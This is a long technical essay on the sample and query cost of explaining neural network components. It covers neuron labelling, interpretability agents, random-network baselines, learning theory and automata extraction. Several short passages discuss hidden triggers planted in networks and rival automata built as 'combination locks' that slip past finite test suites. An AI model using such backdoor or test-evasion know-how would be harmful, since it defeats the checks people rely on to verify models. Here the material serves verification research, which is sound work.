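One standard list has 1,198 concepts. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, *r* is 2.3 percentage points, so the chosen label could be up to 4.6 points worse than the best one. Guaranteeing a label within one point of the best takes about 216,000 images. If some concept fitted the neuron perfectly, about 1,000 images would be enough for 1% error, because a single mistake would rule out a label. Without a perfect label, choosing the best one requires estimating accuracy precisely enough to distinguish,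 for example, 90% from 91%.

Yan and colleagues also simulated a neuron that is on for 5% of images and a concept that appears in 0.1% of them. Accuracy needed fewer images than any other score to settle near its true value. But that value is 95.1%, even though the concept accounts for less than 2% of the neuron's firing, and the explanation "never fires" would score 95.0%. Bad explanations are less likely to do well on other scores, but these can need far more data. One is AUROC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. Ten thousand images would include only about ten with this concept, and the bound for AUROC would be ±0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

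A neuron's label can change with the sample of images used to choose it. As the number of images varied between 100 and 50,000, the labels for one neuron in an image classifier included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and those for another included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". To measure how much labels change, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same images, with repeats allowed, and relabelled each neuron on every sample. With the labelling method NetDissect, neurons in one vision network got their most frequent label in 91% of the samples on average. In another network the figure was only 28%, and it took about seven labels to cover 90% of the samples.

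One proposal is to report the whole set of frequent labels, which serves much the same purpose as a surviving set. A theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label, provided that the right label is on the list and beats the others by a clear margin. The proof assumes that the rounds are independent trials. This assumption seems too generous because every round reuses the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could skew them all.

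### Agents that choose their own inputs

Most descriptions of neurons in language models start from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. These passages aren't a random sample, so none of these bounds applies to what a describing model infers from them. Researchers can still score the finished description on fresh text, and recent work uses more demanding scores than the correlation between predicted and real activations. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description alone, and measured how much of the damage this undid. For strong activations, the substitution undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

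Another approach is to let the describing model run its own experiments. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions, so that they knew the right answer for each. Some functions do arithmetic, some rearrange strings, and others imitate neurons that respond to one topic, such as plants, or to either of two. Many have a deliberate exception. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. An agent built on a language model chose inputs, saw the outputs, revised its description and decided when to stop.

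The agents did better than methods that describe a fixed set of examples, but the best one failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. They tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. The agents used 2023 models, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

The way *FIND* scores descriptions can also overlook a missing exception. One test gives a judge model the description and three input–output pairs, one from the function and two from unrelated functions, and the judge has to pick the function's pair. "Returns the capital" would pass with Germany and Berlin even if the function makes an exception for Asia. For numerical functions, a program passes if its squared error is below a tenth of the function's average squared size. For the absolute value of *x* between −128 and 128, a program that ignored an exception ten units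 wide would have an error of a few hundredths at most. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore ask separately where the exception is.

Rott Shaham and colleagues later built MAIA (2024), an agent that designs experiments on the insides of vision models and uses the results to refine its hypotheses. Several later systems work in a similar way. In *NeuronScope* (2026), agents repeatedly revise a description according to how the neuron responds. The paper attributes the vagueness of earlier descriptions to forcing a single description onto neurons with several unrelated patterns. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates other agents, some to extract autoencoder features and some to explain them.

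The freedom to experiment may not help. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent could write new prompts, read attention patterns, see which words an internal state favoured, and replace the component's output with its output on another prompt. It made 6,382 such requests, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds. A second system received one fixed batch of results and wrote its description in a single pass. GPT-5 then judged which human explanation each description matched, and the agent did about as well as the single-pass system.

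Haklay and colleagues give reasons to distrust this result as a measure of either system. Claude showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues, and experiments add nothing when the answer is already memorised. The human explanations were also not always right. Researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 34% to 50%, which is too low to say that the head usually attends most to the previous token. The original label came from prompts for one particular task, so it may describe those prompts better than general text.

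Haklay and colleagues suggest checking whether components with the same description are interchangeable in the network, as an alternative to matching human answers. This check requires no expert opinion, but two interchangeable components could share a wrong description.

### Comparing with a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis at the time tested many spots without allowing for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. Similarly, a researcher who compares a neuron with 1,000 irrelevant concepts, and accepts any match that chance would produce one time in twenty, can expect about 50 false matches. The ln|*C*| term in the sampling formula allows for the number of comparisons.

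Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, and a deeper one that more data won't fix. They cite studies in which most of the common methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *b* out of *B* random copies score at least as high as the real network, the *p*-value, which measures how easily chance could explain the result, is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*).

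A simple classifier trained on the activations of any layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 20 random copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their random counterparts. The comparison can also confirm a discovery, as in the last layers of Pythia-160M, where the activations for place names predicted latitude and longitude clearly better than those of random copies did.

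With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer could pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only by beating every copy. Some layers may therefore have failed because the test had little power.

Comparing a trained network with random networks tests whether training had anything to do with a result, which the sampling bounds don't address. A random network passes on information about its input words, and those words reveal something about whether a review is positive. "These activations predict sentiment" can therefore be true of a random network, and a large enough sample would confirm it. Researchers need the comparison to claim that a network has learned a concept, but not to find out which function a neuron computes.

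### Counting queries for approximate explanations

Two papers from 2026 count the queries needed for approximate explanations when the researcher controls the inputs.

LIME and KernelSHAP are two popular methods for explaining a model's output on one input. Both hide random selections of the input's parts, record how the output changes, and fit a weighted sum with one weight per part. The sum only approximates the model, and Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the mismatch as noise on a communication line. If it takes *H* bits to specify which parts matter, and each answer conveys at most *b* bits, then identifying them reliably takes at least *H*/*b* queries. They prove that with fewer, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, however the researcher chooses the queries and analyses the answers.

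When each answer gives one bit, this is the counting limit for exact search, which was 28 queries for finding three required concepts among 1,105. If noise reduces each answer to a tenth of a bit, the minimum rises to 278 queries. When *k* of *d* parts matter, *H* is about *k* · log<sub>2</sub>(*d*/*k*). If every part matters and the researcher wants all the weights, *H* grows in proportion to *d*.

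The limit implies that a finer explanation can be worse. Karakaya and Ercetin used 800 queries to explain a model's response to a photograph of an astronaut. Their method located the face when the picture was divided into about 60 regions, but failed when it used about 10,000 individual pixels. If each weight can take 16 values, 60 regions require 240 bits, or 0.3 bits per answer, while 10,000 pixels require 40,000 bits, or 50 bits per answer.

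They also tested how close practical methods come to the limit, using 12 parts, two of which mattered. An exhaustive search over all pairs began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. The method modelled on LIME needed more, and the one modelled on KernelSHAP needed the most. In another experiment, the parts interacted, so the effect of hiding one depended on which others were hidden. The error rate levelled off above zero, even without random noise, because a weighted sum cannot represent interactions and they act as noise. With a larger class of explanations that included interactions, the same answers could serve as evidence, but there would be more explanations to tell apart.

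The second paper, *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* by Koriche and Bounia (2026), studies how to find a small set of features that best predicts a classifier's output over all inputs. A set's score is how often the output stays the same when one takes a random input and redraws every feature outside the set. For the component that fires when features 2, 5 and 7 are on, with all inputs equally likely, the full set scores 100%. Features 2 and 5 alone score 87.5%, and the empty set scores 78% because the component usually doesn't fire.

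The method finds a set of features whose score is within ε of the best for its size, with a chosen level of confidence. The number of queries grows only a little faster than the number of features. For on/off features, it also grows with 4<sup>*k*</sup>/ε<sup>4</sup>, where *k* is the largest number of features the set may contain, so raising *k* by one requires about four times as many queries.

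With ten features, *k* = 3, 90% confidence and the ε of 0.35 used in most of the experiments, the guarantee takes about 97 billion queries by the formulas, for a component with only 1,024 possible inputs. The guarantee would also be uninformative, because the set with no features is already within 0.35 of the best score. Such a method can use fewer queries than trying every input only when there are many more features.

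In practice it did much better than its guarantee. Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the prescribed samples on neural networks trained on nine real datasets, and found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs. A greedy method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step, found it in 211. The greedy method did far worse on rules of the form "fires when an odd number of these features are on", succeeding in only 7 of 120 runs with two or more relevant features. Knowing only some of the features in such a rule is no better than knowing none, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing which one to add first.

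### Main jobs and rare inputs

The claim that neurons are easy to understand is also about averages. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of Qwen3-32B's neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have both changed since then, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

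A neuron with one main function can also have others. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues report a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. They argue that strong activations account for most of neurons' effect on a model's predictions, since setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised a model's average loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Replying to both in the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

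A 2.9% rise in average loss could mean that predictions get slightly worse everywhere, or that they stay the same on 999 tokens in a thousand while the loss on the remaining one rises by 29 times the average. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but it doesn't show what happens in cases too rare to appear in the sample.

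An explanation that is wrong once in a million inputs is good enough for many purposes, such as learning what a neuron usually contributes or choosing which neurons to study next. If some errors matter more than others, the researcher can draw test inputs in proportion to the harm an error would do, and the sampling formula then applies to harm instead of frequency. For example, a hospital could test mostly on questions about drug doses. This works only when someone can identify the dangerous inputs in advance.

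Another option is to search for exceptions. If an exception appears in one in a million ordinary passages but in one in a hundred of those an agent writes, 300 of the agent's passages will probably reveal it, instead of three million ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues have shown that written text can produce activations that ordinary text does not, since theirs made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. However, they wrote it from the neurons' descriptions, a method that finds extreme cases of a known behaviour but could easily miss an unknown one. If a search finds nothing, the researcher can't use that result to bound the error without knowing how likely the search was to find an exception if one existed.

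Average accuracy is least useful against an opponent. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in a network also decides when to use it, so how often it appears in ordinary text doesn't show how often it will matter. They can also make the trigger as rare as they like. If it is a sequence of four particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, four random tokens would match it about once in six billion billion attempts.

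## Inputs of unlimited length: identification in the limit

The components in the earlier examples had a fixed number of possible inputs, so a researcher with enough time could try them all. Text, however, can be any length. Language models limit how much text they read at once, but the limit is too high for a researcher to try every text within it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts exactly 100 tokens long has 470 digits. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a black-box check that must be right about every text up to a given length needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of such texts. It is therefore simpler to treat the inputs as unlimited in length and ask what a researcher can still find out.

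### Being right eventually

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed identification in the limit, a goal that suits inputs of unlimited length. Part of his motivation was to understand how children learn a language. People revise their assumptions about a language as they hear more of it, and never know whether those assumptions are completely right.

In Gold's model, a learner receives answers one at a time, without end, and names an explanation after each one. The learner identifies a component in the limit if, after finitely many answers, it names a correct explanation and never changes it. A class of explanations is identifiable in the limit if a single method achieves this for every explanation in it.

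A method called identification by enumeration works for many classes of explanations. It requires a list of the explanations, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, *f*<sub>3</sub> and so on, and a program that calculates what each one predicts for any input. The researcher tries every input in turn, shortest first, and after each answer chooses the first explanation on the list that fits all the answers so far.

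To see why it works, let *f*<sub>*k*</sub> be the first correct explanation on the list. Each of the *k* − 1 explanations before it is wrong on at least one input, which the researcher reaches after finitely many queries. Once the researcher has tried one such input for each of them, *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is the first explanation that fits, and no later answer can contradict it. The researcher changes explanation at most *k* − 1 times.

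The researcher can't tell when this has happened, because *k* is unknown. An explanation that has fitted a billion answers may be *f*<sub>*k*</sub>, or it may be an earlier one whose first wrong prediction is on a longer text.

The method also requires that every prediction can be calculated. A list of all computer programs would not work, because some programs run forever on some inputs and no general procedure can determine which.

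### Stopping and being right

Suppose a component reads text and either fires or stays silent after each symbol. A researcher is considering the following rules:

- The unlimited rule: the component fires whenever at least one bracket is open.
- The depth-*d* rule, for each *d* from 1 upwards: the component does the same, but falls silent for good once more than *d* brackets have been open at the same time.

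Identification by enumeration handles this class easily. The researcher puts the unlimited rule first on the list, then tests the component on one opening bracket, two in a row, three in a row and so on. If the component first stops responding at six brackets, it follows the depth-5 rule. If it never stops responding, the researcher keeps the unlimited rule forever, which is correct. The researcher changes their mind at most once.

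A researcher who has to report a result would rather stop at some point and know that the answer is right. Learning theorists call this finite identification, and it demands much more of the class than identification in the limit does. The queries made before stopping must rule out every rival, so every explanation in the class needs a finite teaching set. This condition is also sufficient if a program can compute the teaching sets. The researcher then keeps trying inputs until they include the whole teaching set of some explanation that fits the answers.

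Every depth-*d* rule has a teaching set of at most two queries, so a researcher can confirm any limit that the component has. The component fires after *d* opening brackets, which excludes the smaller limits, and is silent after *d* + 1, which excludes the larger limits and the unlimited rule. The unlimited rule has no finite teaching set, because the depth-*D* rule gives the same answers on any test whose deepest nesting is *D*. A researcher can therefore never confirm that the component has no limit.

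The plain rule with single-exception rivals was hard to confirm for the same reason, but 1,024 queries were enough in that case. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) uses an infinite version of that class, in which a teaching set for the plain rule would have to contain infinitely many inputs. The paper also shows that no program can decide, from a description of an infinite family, whether every member has a finite teaching set. This problem is considerably harder than deciding whether a program will halt.

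### Positive examples alone

Queries give labelled examples, which show both where a component fires and where it doesn't. Gold also studied learners who see only positive examples. Researchers are in that position when they collect only the passages on which a neuron fires.

The bracket rules are not identifiable from positive examples, even in the limit. Suppose some learner could identify every depth-*d* rule. Someone could show it depth-1 passages on which the component fires until it outputs the depth-1 rule, then add depth-2 passages until it outputs the depth-2 rule, and so on. Each stage must end, because the passages shown so far are consistent with a component that has that depth limit, and the learner can identify every such rule. If the sequence eventually includes every passage on which the unlimited rule fires, it is a fair presentation of that rule, but the learner keeps changing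 its answer and so never identifies the rule.

Gold used this argument to prove that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite set of inputs and at least one infinite set. Each set here stands for the explanation "fires on exactly these inputs". The finite automata form one such class. A learner can identify them from labelled answers, because a program can list the automata and calculate what each one does.

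Since positive examples can never refute an explanation that is too broad, a learner must avoid broad explanations until the examples rule out the narrower ones. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when this is possible. Each explanation *L* needs a tell-tale, a finite set *T* of inputs on which *L* fires, such that no narrower explanation in the class fires on all of *T*. Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can therefore name *L* without missing a narrower explanation that fits. A program must also be able to list the members of *T*, although it needn't signal when the list is complete. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the resulting method, in which the learner names the first explanation that covers all the examples and whose tell-tale, as far as the program has listed it, is among them.

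For the conjunction "2, 5 and 7", the input with only those three features on is a tell-tale, because no narrower conjunction fires on it. The broader rule "2 and 5" also fires on that input, but the learner can safely keep guessing "2, 5 and 7", because if "2 and 5" were the true rule, an example without feature 7 would eventually appear. The unlimited bracket rule has no tell-tale, because any finite set of passages has a greatest depth *D*, and the narrower depth-*D* rule fires on all of them.

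A small change to a class can determine whether it is identifiable from positive examples. Angluin considered patterns made of letters in a fixed order, with some parts repeated. If each repeated part must appear at least once, the class is identifiable, because any given text fits only finitely many patterns. If repeated parts can also be absent, the class is not identifiable, provided that the alphabet has at least two letters.

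### Machines with a known number of states

A finite automaton, the kind of machine Edward Moore studied, has a fixed number of internal states, each of which either fires or doesn't. The depth-*d* rule needs *d* + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to *d* and one for when the input has exceeded depth *d*. The unlimited rule would need a new state for every depth, so no finite automaton can compute it.

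If the researcher knows a limit on the number of states in an unknown automaton, only finitely many automata are possible, and a finite test can confirm any of them. Moore's theorem that no finite experiment can identify an unknown automaton then doesn't apply. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gave a systematic way to build such a test, now called the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii had found independently. Chow meant it for checking software designs and tried it on systems for computer graphics, process control and telephone switching.

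Suppose the proposed automaton has *n* states, none of them redundant, and the real component may have up to *e* more. The researcher can restart the component before each test, and builds the tests in three steps:

1. For each state of the proposed automaton, find a text that leads to it.
2. Extend each of these texts with every possible sequence of *e* + 1 symbols.
3. Extend each result with a few short sequences that tell the proposed states apart by their outputs.

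A component that passes all the tests and has no more than *n* + *e* states agrees with the proposed automaton on every text of any length.

The empty text, "(" and "((" lead to the three states of the depth-1 rule. One more opening bracket is enough to tell the states apart, since the component is silent and then fires in the first state, fires and then goes silent in the second, and stays silent in the third. If the only symbols are the two brackets and *e* is 0, four tests are enough: ")(", "()(", "(()(" and "((((". The researcher sees the output after every symbol, so each test also includes all its shorter beginnings.

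In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) give the general number of tests as on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>*k*<sup>*e*+1</sup>, where *k* is the number of symbols. For the depth-1 rule, the number is exactly (3*k* − 2)*k*<sup>*e*</sup>.

| Extra states allowed | Tests with 2 symbols | Tests with 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | about 150,000 |
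| 1 | 8 | about 7.5 billion |
| 2 | 16 | about 375 trillion |
| 3 | 32 | about 19 billion billion |
| 10 | 4,096 | about 10<sup>52</sup> |

No set of tests can avoid this growth in the worst case, because a rival automaton can use its *e* extra states as a combination lock. It behaves like the proposed automaton until it reads one particular sequence of *e* + 1 symbols, then fires when the proposed automaton would not. Each extra state records that one more symbol was correct, so three extra states are enough for a hidden trigger of four tokens. The tests have to contain every possible sequence of *e* + 1 symbols, or they will miss some rival.

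Three extra states is also a small allowance. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. If a component that follows the depth-1 rule also tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, it could have six states instead of three.

Chow left the limit on the number of states to human judgement, based on the design. An engineer can make a reasonable guess that way, but it is hard to do so for a trained network. A recurrent network that carries forward 50 numbers has 2<sup>50</sup> possible states (about 1.1 quadrillion) even if each number counts only as high or low, and that limit is far too large for the W-method.

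### Angluin's L* algorithm

The W-method checks a proposed automaton. In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds an unknown automaton using membership queries and equivalence queries.

L* uses the fact that two texts must lead to different states if some continuation produces different answers after them. It keeps a table whose rows are texts and whose columns are continuations, and treats texts with identical rows as leading to the same state. Whenever extending a listed text by one symbol gives a new row, L* adds the extended text to the table. Once no new rows appear, the table describes an automaton, which L* proposes. A counterexample supplies a new continuation that distinguishes two states L* had treated as one.

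Suppose the component follows the depth-1 rule. L* first finds that the component doesn't fire on the empty text, fires after "(" and doesn't fire after "((". The table has no continuations yet, so L* can't distinguish "((" from the empty text. It therefore proposes a two-state automaton, which predicts that the component will fire after "(((". The component doesn't, so L* adds the continuation "(" to the table as a new column.

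| Text | As it stands | With one more "(" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | silent | fires |
| ( | fires | silent |
| (( | silent | silent |

The table now has three different rows, and the second proposal is correct. The whole search takes 11 membership queries. In general, each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* finds an automaton with *n* states after at most *n* proposals.

Those 11 texts are exactly the four tests from the W-method and all their beginnings, so the queries already exclude every rival with three states or fewer. L* needs the equivalence query only to exclude larger automata, which takes many more tests.

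Even a source of genuine counterexamples doesn't guarantee a quick search when the class is infinite. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) give the example of functions that fire on exactly one whole number, with counterexamples drawn at random so that large numbers are rare. If the right number is large enough, the counterexample will nearly always be the number the learner has just proposed, which rules out only that number.

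### Extracting automata from networks

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a trained network with certainty. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a substitute that uses white-box access. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, which is all it carries forward. Weiss and colleagues divided the space of these lists into regions and treated each region as a state. This gave them a second, rough automaton to compare with the one L* produced.

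When the two automata disagreed about a text, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, the text became a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one. Every counterexample found this way is real, but the search ends when the two automata agree, and both could still be wrong about the network.

The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven small benchmark languages. On networks trained to recognise random languages, it recovered the target exactly in 36 of 54 runs.

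The method also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their task. One network had perfect scores on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples of simple email addresses, but the method quickly found that the network accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

In an experiment closely resembling the bracket rules above, Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to accept texts in which every bracket has a partner. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The proposals reached a depth of 8 for both networks. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples, they reached depths of only 2 and 3. If the networks had learned the general rule, the sequence would never have ended, because no finite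 automaton can express that rule. But one of the last counterexamples for one network was an unbalanced text that the network accepted, so that network followed neither the general rule nor any depth-limited version of it.

Transformers don't carry a single state from one token to the next, so later researchers had to find a substitute for that state. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used the transformer's activations just before its output as the state. They trained small transformers on seven languages, three times each, and extracted the target automaton in 19 of the 21 runs.

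Two of those 19 successes are misleading. Both involve the language of sequences with an odd number of ones, which the transformers got right only for sequences shorter than those in training. The extraction still returned the textbook automaton in two of three runs. On sequences of 100 symbols, the extracted automata matched the transformers' last ten outputs only about half the time on average, no better than guessing. The search had presumably stopped while the sequences were still short enough for the transformers to be right.

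Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers on accepted sequences alone. For languages in which no continuation can be accepted after one wrong symbol, the transformers failed to learn to reject those continuations. Their training data contained no counterexample to the broader rule that accepts them. A researcher who held that rule and saw only positive examples would not find a counterexample either.

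A richer class can include the general bracket rule. Grammars, for example, can describe nesting of any depth. In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine extracted grammars from a transformer trained on balanced brackets (*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*). They had only black-box access and used random samples in place of equivalence queries. An existing method assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced text and never queries the network on such texts. With that assumption, 136 membership queries were enough to recover the exact two-rule grammar of balanced brackets.

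When da Silva and Yovine removed the assumption, the transformer accepted unbalanced texts in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. The grammar was clearly a poor description of what the transformer accepts, though this fraction isn't an error rate because the queries weren't a random sample. Even for balanced texts, the claim about unlimited depth comes from the choice of class, since the random samples in this experiment were at most five levels deep.

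### Changing one's mind

Identification in the limit allows any finite number of wrong explanations before the right one, so theorists also count how often a learner changes its explanation. Finite identification allows no changes, but the bracket rules need one change. If a component follows a known rule with an unknown but finite number of exceptions, no fixed number of changes is enough, because every new exception may force another.

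The philosopher Kevin Kelly used this measure to defend a preference for simple explanations in "Justification as Truth-Finding Efficiency" (2004). Suppose a researcher has seen no exceptions to a rule but guesses that there is one. If there is none, the researcher must eventually switch to the plain rule to reach the truth. An exception could then appear and force a second change. A researcher who had held the plain rule from the start would have changed only once. Kelly concludes that a researcher who is sure to reach the truth and wants the fewest changes in the worst case should never assume more complexity than the answers require.

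For Kelly, one explanation is simpler than another if, however many answers fit the first, later answers could still show that the second is correct. By this measure, the unlimited bracket rule is simpler than any rule with a depth limit, because a limit could always show up later. The argument doesn't assume that the world is simple or that simple explanations are more likely. It also doesn't measure simplicity by the length of a description, which depends on the language used. The unlimited rule, for example, takes two lines as a grammar but infinitely many states as an automaton.

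Simon Fitzpatrick objected in "Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency" (2013) that Kelly's argument gives no reason to trust the simplest explanation's predictions. The objection seems right for anyone who has to rely on a component. After a thousand answers without an exception, Kelly's argument supports keeping the plain rule because that is the most efficient route to the truth, but it doesn't show how likely the next answer is to be an exception.

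### When someone has to decide

A guarantee of success in the limit does not show whether any particular guess is correct. If a method works in the limit, so does a version of it that guesses "never fires" for the first trillion queries and only then starts to learn. Someone deciding today whether to rely on an explanation can't tell from the guarantee alone whether the method has started to learn.

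The guarantee is more useful when the decision is easy to reverse. Suppose an operator runs a component every day, compares each output with what the current explanation predicts, and moves to the next explanation on the list that fits whenever the two differ. If the right explanation is number *k* on the list, there will be at most *k* − 1 wrong predictions, regardless of which inputs arrive or in what order. This bound is useful if each mistake does little harm and someone notices it, but it doesn't help if the first mistake is disastrous, as it might be with a hidden trigger.

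To make a decision that can't be reversed, the researcher needs some limit, whether on the number of states, the acceptable error or the length of the input. A length limit can be very effective if the class of possible explanations is narrow. For example, if a model reads at most 100,000 tokens, a single query of 100,000 opening brackets could settle the question about nesting. If the component fires at the end, the remaining bracket rules all agree on every text the model can read. But if the class includes every possible function, the same length limit still leaves far too many texts to try.

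## Finer answers: real-valued outputs and gradients

In most of the examples so far, a component either fired or stayed silent. Real components usually return a number, such as a neuron's activation, and one number can be enough to tell apart explanations that yes-or-no tests can't, however many we run.

Suppose a component reads one measurement, which can be any real number, and fires when the measurement reaches some cutoff. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), Liu and Zhu point out that no finite set of yes-or-no answers identifies the cutoff. It could be anywhere between the highest tested measurement at which the component stays silent and the lowest at which it fires. If the component instead returns the measurement minus the cutoff, one query reveals the cutoff exactly.

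### Weighted sums

A component is affine if its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias:

*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> + *b*.

With ten inputs there are 11 unknown numbers, and 11 queries determine them. Setting every input to 0 gives the bias. Setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 gives the bias plus that input's weight. Any other *n* + 1 queries work if they are in general position, which means no flat surface (a line for two inputs, a plane for three) contains them all.

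As with threshold neurons, if you make only *n* queries, there is always a way to change the weights and bias without changing any answer. Confirming a set of weights therefore takes *n* + 1 queries, as many as finding them from scratch. By comparison, a threshold neuron with ten on/off inputs, which outputs only yes or no instead of its sum, can take 1,024 queries to confirm.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. For an affine component, these rates are the weights. One query that returns both the output and the gradient is therefore enough to find the weights and the bias, since the bias is the output minus the weighted sum of the inputs. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start from this example in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*.

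These queries don't test whether the component is affine, because any 11 answers at points in general position fit some affine function of ten inputs exactly. A twelfth query could show that the component isn't affine.

### Finding where a ReLU neuron is active

Many neurons apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to their weighted sum. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When the sum is negative, the output and the gradient are both zero, so the query reveals only that the sum isn't positive.

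Once the researcher has found an input on which the neuron is active, the gradient at that input gives the weights. Without gradients, the researcher can find each weight by nudging one of the neuron's inputs at a time. Equal steps up and down give sums that average to the original positive sum, so at least one of the two steps keeps the neuron active. If there is room to step both ways, a neuron with ten inputs takes at most 20 more queries.

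Finding an active input can take much longer. Suppose each of the ten inputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With weights of +1 or −1 and a bias of −9.5, a neuron is active only near one of the 1,024 corners, where every input is 1 or −1. Confirming that a neuron is never active therefore takes a query near every corner. Querying the corners themselves is enough, because a weighted sum always reaches its highest value at a corner. A threshold neuron with yes-or-no answers takes the same number of queries, since finer answers add no information while they are all zero. If the inputs have no limits, no finite number of queries can confirm that a neuron is never active.

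### Sontag's theorem

*For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* (Sontag, 2001) proves a general result that covers many networks. The intended application was cell biology. In one example, 11 measurements at randomly chosen doses and times are enough to identify the five unknown parameters in a model of an enzyme and its messenger RNA.

In general, if a model has *r* parameters, 2*r* + 1 randomly chosen experiments will separate every two parameter settings that any experiment could separate. A random list fails with probability zero. The same list works for every setting, so the researcher has no need to adapt it to earlier answers. The theorem has three conditions:

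1. The researcher knows the form of the model and lacks only the values of its parameters. For a neural network, this means knowing the architecture (how many layers and neurons there are, and how they connect) and the activation function.
2. Every answer is exact, to infinitely many digits.
3. The output is an analytic function of the parameters and of the experiment, both of which vary continuously. A function is analytic if a convergent power series gives its values near each point. Polynomials and exponentials are examples. An analytic function can't be zero throughout some small region unless it is zero everywhere.

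The number 2*r* + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of settings consists of 2*r* numbers. If the two settings give different functions, requiring them to agree on a random input imposes one equation, which lowers the dimension of the set of undetected pairs by one. After 2*r* queries, isolated pairs may remain, and one more query removes them.

Some models need fewer queries. An affine component with ten inputs has 11 parameters, so the theorem allows 23 queries where 11 are enough. But Sontag also showed that no smaller number works for every model. For example, the model

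cos *a* + *λ* sin *a* + *λ*<sup>2</sup>e<sup>*a*</sup> sin 2*a*

has one parameter, *a* > 0, and the researcher chooses *λ*. Three random values of *λ* separate all the distinguishable settings, but no two values do. Confirming one known setting takes only *r* + 1 random queries, because then only the rival's *r* numbers can vary.

In *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues prove the same bound for neural networks with analytic activation functions, including transformers. One example is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A network with ten inputs, one layer of 20 tanh neurons and one output has 241 parameters, so 483 queries are enough. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, the bound is about 250 million queries. The researcher would also have to query GPT-2 with vectors that don't correspond to any token, because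 text doesn't vary continuously.

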